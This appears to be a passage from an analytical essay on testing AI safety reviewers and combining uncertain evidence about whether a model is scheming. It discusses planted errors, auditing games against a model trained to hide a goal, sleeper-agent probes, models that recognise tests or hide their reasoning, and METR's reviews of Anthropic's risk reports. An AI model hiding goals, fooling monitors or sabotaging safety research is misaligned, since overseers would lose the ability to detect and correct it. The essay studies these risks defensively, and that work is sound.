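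In the same study, each agent could send its drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the paper itself. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so they cannot tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A fuller test would have included some good papers. One outside reviewing tool failed even this limited test, because it recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its praise in their final reports.

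The "known answer" in this study was an expert's opinion. The graders are co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and published the reviews so that others could check them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the design is hard to scale because grading takes an expert days.

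A panel reviewing safety methods would be better tested on unpublished measurements. Suppose the company has twenty detectors that it fitted to an older model and later tried on the current one. It could give the panel each detector's original write-up and ask which detectors still worked on the current model. If the panel's answers are no more accurate than a simple rule, such as "every detector scoring above 95% will carry over", the company has little reason to trust the panel's opinion about the next model. The company can use each case only once, because reviewers who have heard the result can no longer be tested on it.

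### Planted errors

Finished research may contain undetected errors. To know which errors a reviewer should find, testers can insert their own, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries and McAleese and colleagues did with code.

Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the company hides 40 errors in a long safety proposal. The reviewers find 28 of them, or 70%, along with 14 errors that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 14 are 70% of the real errors:

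14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

So the proposal probably had 20 real errors, and the reviewers missed six. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 84%, which would mean 17 to 25 real errors.

The assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to find causes a much larger problem. Suppose there are easy errors, which these reviewers find 90% of the time, and hard ones, which they find 10% of the time. If the company planted 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones, the reviewers would find 27 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, which makes the same 28. But several different mixtures of real errors would lead them to find 14:

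| Real easy errors | Real hard errors | Real errors found | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 | 46 |

The company sees 28 and 14 in every row, so it would estimate six missed errors each time. Removing 90 of the easy errors from a set of 100 easy and 50 hard ones gives the last row. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for approval to have this kind of effect on an AI author's work. Human authors produce a milder form of the effect when they correct the errors they notice before submitting.

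Using two groups of reviewers instead of planted errors has the same problem. If one group finds ten real errors, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, which is again 20. The calculation assumes that an error missed by one group is no harder than average for the other to find. If the same errors are hard for both, the groups' findings will overlap more than expected and the estimate will be too low.

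Testers can make planted errors more realistic by reusing errors that earlier reviewers missed, or by asking an AI model to write errors and keeping only those that a separate panel misses. If the reviewers found only 30% of these, the company would calculate a total of about 47 from the same 14 real errors. It could treat that as a more cautious estimate, though not as an upper limit, since the real errors might be even harder to find. It should also give the reviewers some clean sections, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find all 40 planted errors.

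### Models with a hidden flaw

A team can plant a flaw in an AI model as well as in a document. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have some undesirable goal or habit, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* names a study by Marks and others as the existing work closest to its plan for testing safety researchers.

In that study, published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would overrate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the hidden goal, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

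The result suggests that access matters, and that a company should give its auditors more than chat access. It is weak evidence about how often audits succeed, because even if the four teams were a fair sample, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. If audits catch 75% of such goals and never raise a false alarm, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 6%. If they catch only 19%, it falls to about 17%, and if they catch 99%, it falls to about 0.2%. All four teams also audited the same model, so their results do not show how well they would find a different flaw.

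Deliberate flaws may also be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe much like the lie detector. Other researchers had used such a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% at telling flawed programs from sound ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues improved the method, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading programs had come from training for approval.

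This experiment is the closest one here to the lie-detector proposal's step from requested to unrequested lies. Its result is a reason not to assume that a detector that works on requested lies will also work on unrequested ones. But the researchers tried only one family of probes on a small model, so a different detector might still work. The model may also not have known that its programs were wrong, in which case there was no deception to detect. A reviewer could ask the lie-detector team to repeat the experiment with a model that demonstrably knows the right answer.

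### When a result carries over

Testers can know the answer to a case only if somebody could already work it out, waited to see what happened, or built the fault in. The test cases are therefore easier, older or less consequential than a decision about a new and more capable model. Sandwiching needs experts who can still judge the work. A finished study concerns models that already exist. People can plant only flaws that they, or an AI model helping them, can think of, and only in models that are safe to experiment on. The new decision differs from the test cases in all these respects, so no test score applies to it directly.

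Failure on these tests is easier to interpret than success. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* argues that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find subtler ones. If a panel misses half the errors planted in a proposal about today's model, the company has good reason not to trust it to review a proposal about the next model. A panel that finds nearly all of them may still be unreliable on that later proposal.

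A good score deserves more weight if it stays good as the test cases become more like the real one. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether an oversight method still works on harder problems and with more capable models. The company could test its panel on flaws in a small, a medium and a large model. If the panel misses 5%, 10% and then 20% of them, the company should expect it to miss considerably more in the next model. If it misses about 5% each time, the company has some reason to expect a similar rate in the next model, provided that model is not a much bigger step than the others. It would help if the panel wrote down its expected score before each test, since a correct prediction is better evidence than a trend noticed afterwards.

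The company should also test the panel against an opponent, such as a group that knows exactly how the panel works and is rewarded for getting an unsound proposal past it. This imitates a scheming model, or training that selects for whatever reviewers miss, better than randomly planted errors do. The company can also check whether the procedure would have caught past accidental failures, such as a fault that users found after release, with the evidence available at the time.

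When the procedure relies on watching a model's behaviour, the testers need to know whether the model can tell a test from real use. UK AISI, the institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, examined this while testing whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. When its researchers ran real tasks through their testing software, the models could not reliably tell those runs from the original records. However, the models could partly recognise the scenarios invented to tempt them into sabotage. The institute found no sabotage, but that is more reassuring for the real tasks than for the invented scenarios. The result would also be stronger if the same procedure had caught a model trained to commit sabotage.

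Finally, the company needs a reason to think that what makes the reviewers succeed in the tests will still be true of the next model. A panel that catches faulty detectors by asking whether the test data overlap with the training data can ask the same question about any model. But if the panel relies on today's models contradicting themselves under questioning, it may stop succeeding when models become more consistent. Recchia and colleagues found that many participants who recognized a wrong answer did so by catching the model in a contradiction, and they warn that a competent deceiver would avoid such contradictions.

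## Combining uncertain judgements into a decision

Even a panel that has done well on test cases will give the company only partial verdicts on the real case. It might judge that the accuracy figure is sound, that the claim about unrequested lies is doubtful, and that a few experiments on small models give some evidence for or against the method. Someone has to combine these findings into an overall safety assessment and then make a decision.

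Bowkis and colleagues use the term "assessment" broadly, to include a full safety case, a company's risk report or one person's opinion. An assessment should show a low risk that the next model is scheming, and it should be calibrated, meaning that about one in fifty of the models it gives a 2% chance of scheming really are scheming. A calibrated assessment that shows a high risk stops the deployment. An assessment is dangerous when it shows a low risk but is badly calibrated, because a scheming model could then be deployed.

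Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines four smaller claims to support one of its main claims, that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which the company has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Two of the smaller claims conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can together justify a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If models can recognise tests, for example, the company's assessment of its new models and its good experience with earlier ones could both be misleading.

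### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose the company runs ten studies of its next model, each using a different detector fitted to requested lies. The model passes a study if the detector finds no sign of scheming. A safe model passes each study 90% of the time, and a scheming model passes 30% of the time. Before the studies, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and the model then passes all ten.

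The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that the model is scheming divided by the chance that it is safe. They start at 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the studies are independent, each pass multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, which is a third:

0.25 × (0.3 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰ = 0.0000042

That is a chance of about 4 in a million. But all ten detectors rest on claim 7, that unrequested lies leave the same traces as requested ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is false, and that a scheming model would then pass each study 90% of the time, just like a safe one. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is now:

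0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.035

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A scheming model is therefore about a tenth as likely as a safe one to pass all ten, so the odds of scheming fall only from 0.25 to 0.025. That is a 2.4% chance, more than 5,000 times the first answer.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
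|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 20 | Under 1 in 10 billion | 2.4% |

After the first few studies, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that claim 7 is false, in which case the studies cannot distinguish a scheming model from a safe one. Ten more clean results would lower the chance of scheming by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The first ten also raise the chance that claim 7 is false from 10% to 12%, because detectors that miss scheming produce more clean results.

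One equally good study that did not depend on claim 7 would lower the chance of scheming to 0.8%. The company could also test claim 7 directly. If a true claim passed the test 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of scheming to 0.3% and a failure would raise it to 11%. The practical rule is to test the shared assumption before adding studies. The experiment with a small model rewarded for exaggerating would be such a test, though probably a less accurate one, because claim 7 is about a much larger model.

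### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten AI-written papers all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. Each paper can be right about its results, with honest margins of error, and together they can still produce a badly overconfident assessment.

Such correlations can come from similar training among the agents that write the studies, from human reviewers who share a blind spot, or from a research process that reuses one method or set of concepts across studies. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Even if the company had another developer's model repeat the ten studies and asked outsiders to review them, every detector would still depend on claim 7.

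Checking pairs of papers for overlap can miss a tendency for all of them to be wrong together. Suppose papers A, B and C each have an even chance of being wrong, A and B are independent, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers are then both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as if they were independent. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that set this possibility aside fails at the same time.

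Existing oversight methods mostly avoid having to combine uncertain judgements by splitting a claim into parts that logically imply it, as debate usually does. Once a judge has settled the parts, combining them takes no further judgement. In an overall safety assessment, however, the judgements about the parts are probabilities, which do not determine the answer on their own. If ten claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true could be anything from 0 to 90%, depending on how they are connected. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can specify how claims are connected, but only if it has already identified the connection.

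### Mapping the connections

Engineers who write safety cases face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to map such connections with Bayesian belief networks. This kind of network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to whatever directly depends on it. Each node has a table giving the probability of its fact for each combination of values of the facts that point to it.

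In the ten-study example, one node would stand for whether the model is scheming and another for whether claim 7 is true. Both would have arrows to all ten studies. The table for each study needs four entries:

| Is the model scheming? | Is claim 7 true? | Chance of passing the study |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 90% |
| No | No | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | No | 90% |

Someone enters the ten passes, and a program calculates the 2.4%. The company can then vary the inputs to see which ones matter. If a scheming model passed each study 50% of the time instead of 30% when claim 7 is true, the answer would rise only to 2.5%. If the chance that claim 7 is false were 30% instead of 10%, the answer would rise to 7%, and if that chance were 1%, the answer would fall to about 0.25%. So reviewers should spend their time on claim 7 rather than on each detector's accuracy.

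Experts have to supply both the network's arrows and its probabilities. Twelve yes-or-no facts would require 4,095 probabilities if nothing were known about how they depend on each other, while the network needs at most 42. But each extra fact that a study depends on doubles the size of its table, so a study that depends on five facts needs 32 entries. Many of these entries would be guesses, since nobody has a collection of scheming models to measure how often they pass.

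Leaving out an arrow also assumes that two things are unrelated, and an assumption that nobody thought of will have no node. The company can add a node for "some other fault that all ten studies share". Giving such a fault a 5% chance would raise the 2.4% to 3.5%. The 5% is hard to defend, but leaving the node out is the same as choosing 0%.

### Condensing a body of research

An assessment based on fewer results requires working out fewer connections between them. Three studies form three pairs, while 400 form 79,800. An AI agent could pick out the most important papers, but the company would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance.

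Bowkis and colleagues suggest having the agent produce a small number of new research results that capture as much as possible of the whole collection's findings. A separate agent reads only these results and tries to predict the conclusions of the original studies. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. People could read three experiments closely and repeat them, which they could never do with 400.

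The paper lists this as an idea for future research, and several things would still have to be taken on trust. The score measures how faithfully the new results reproduce the old conclusions, so if all 400 studies wrongly assumed claim 7, even an excellent summary would repeat the mistake. An average score can also hide rare findings. If 396 studies were reassuring and four were alarming, an agent that always predicted "reassuring" would be right 99% of the time. And if the two agents are copies of one model, the reader may fill gaps with shared beliefs that no human reviewer would find on the page. The company could weight alarming results more heavily and use an unrelated model as the reader, but the score still wouldn't test the assumptions behind the original research.

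### How one outside reviewer weighed an assessment

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of this work on real models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine routes to such an outcome, including poisoning the training data of future models. Three general claims supported the whole case: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

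METR assessed 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It also sorted its objections by whether they could change the main conclusion. None of those in the final version could, but three were serious enough to add real uncertainty to a claim. The first was that Opus 4 might keep bad aims out of its written reasoning by habit, without having to plan it. The second was that it might recognise tests in the same way, which would make Anthropic's assessment of its goals less reliable than it looked. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

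The objections about hidden aims and recognised tests work like doubts about claim 7. If a model can hide its aims without writing anything down, monitoring its reasoning and testing its goals can fail together. METR said this disagreement "slightly reduced our confidence in the bottom line". It still thought the risk was low because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The second reason mostly holds even if the model hides its aims, although METR noted that a misaligned model might also have a reason to hide its abilities.

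METR's reviewers also tested an assumption directly. They gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they expected their conclusion to depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The reviewers also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but they had completed only one such interview when they published.

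The reduction in confidence is not quantified, which makes it hard to use in a decision. The review's summary gives the risk as "low", while a later passage gives it as "very low" for use inside the company. The difference can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

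### Outside reviews in 2026

A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but they agreed with it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including their own tests. A company should record the verdict on the conclusion separately from the verdict on the argument, because the next report may contain the same weak argument without outside evidence to support the conclusion.

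Reviewers can also agree about the danger but disagree about whether a company has crossed one of its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold needs a rule for whether the company must act when a crossing is plausible or only when somebody has shown it.

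The public can check less and less of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders choosing whom to believe, as Goldman's novice has to.

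Reviewers' access has improved. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. But METR wrote all the outside reviews described here, and it also ran the pilot assessment of four developers in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If its staff share a mistaken assumption, their reviews will tend to repeat it. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which may help if they use their own methods.

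### Deciding when the two errors have different costs

A probability of scheming does not settle what to do. If the company compares average costs, it should deploy when:

odds of scheming < cost of holding back a safe model ÷ cost of deploying a scheming one

If the odds that the model is scheming are 0.025, deployment makes sense only if releasing a scheming model would be less than 40 times as bad as holding back a safe one. If the company had treated its ten studies as independent, it would have deployed even if releasing a scheming model were 200,000 times as bad. For any ratio between 40 and 200,000, the mistake about correlation alone changes the decision from holding the model back to deploying it.

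The company also has options between full deployment and rejection. The values in the table are invented and scaled so that fully deploying a safe model is worth 1. Testing claim 7 reduces the value by 0.1, and the company then deploys fully if the claim passes and rejects if it fails.

| Choice after ten passes | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is scheming | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
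| Deploy fully | 1 | −100 | −1.46 |
| Deploy for a few limited tasks | 0.3 | −5 | 0.17 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test claim 7 first | 0.72 | −10.1 | 0.46 |

Testing is the best choice here because its result can change the decision. Limited use comes second, and is worthwhile only if the limits hold. The company should not count months of good behaviour in limited use as strong evidence that full deployment is safe, because a scheming model might behave well until it had more to gain.

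Anthropic has taken the middle course. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He was defending his company, but he describes a real drawback, since he thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months.

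When the evidence leaves reviewers undecided, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Rejecting by default puts it on the team, so an open question about claim 7 counts against the detector. This makes sense because nobody can undo a catastrophe, and because the team has the model, the data and the money to run the missing experiment, while an outside critic may have none of them. AI agents can also write persuasive proposals faster than people can refute them, so accepting any proposal nobody had refuted would favour whoever wrote the most.

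A strict panel leaves more sound methods unused. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound. A lenient panel that passes 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the others approves 16 sound and 8 unsound ones. A strict panel that passes 25% and 1% approves 5 sound and about 1 unsound. By being strict, the company loses 11 sound methods and avoids about 7 unsound ones. That is worthwhile if an unsound method could lead to a catastrophe, but not if it would only waste some computing time. Amodei describes the same tradeoff in Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology requests. Letting very few of those requests through means blocking so many harmless ones that biologists joke about it.

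A company that expects reviewers to refuse may also stop asking them or ignore their answer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads Anthropic's current safety policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. If that reading is right, Anthropic can choose how much weight to give an unfavourable review.

The default can therefore depend on what acceptance would allow. If the lie-detector team wants to run its detector on the current model as an extra alarm while keeping every other safeguard, the manager can agree on modest evidence, because a useless detector would do little harm as long as nobody became less careful because of it. If the team wants to release the next model because the detector is running, the manager should refuse until somebody has tested claim 7. The manager should also name the experiment and the result that would reverse the refusal, such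 as catching at least 90% of the exaggerations from a model that learned to exaggerate without instructions. The team then knows what to do next, and the reviewers cannot keep asking for more studies.
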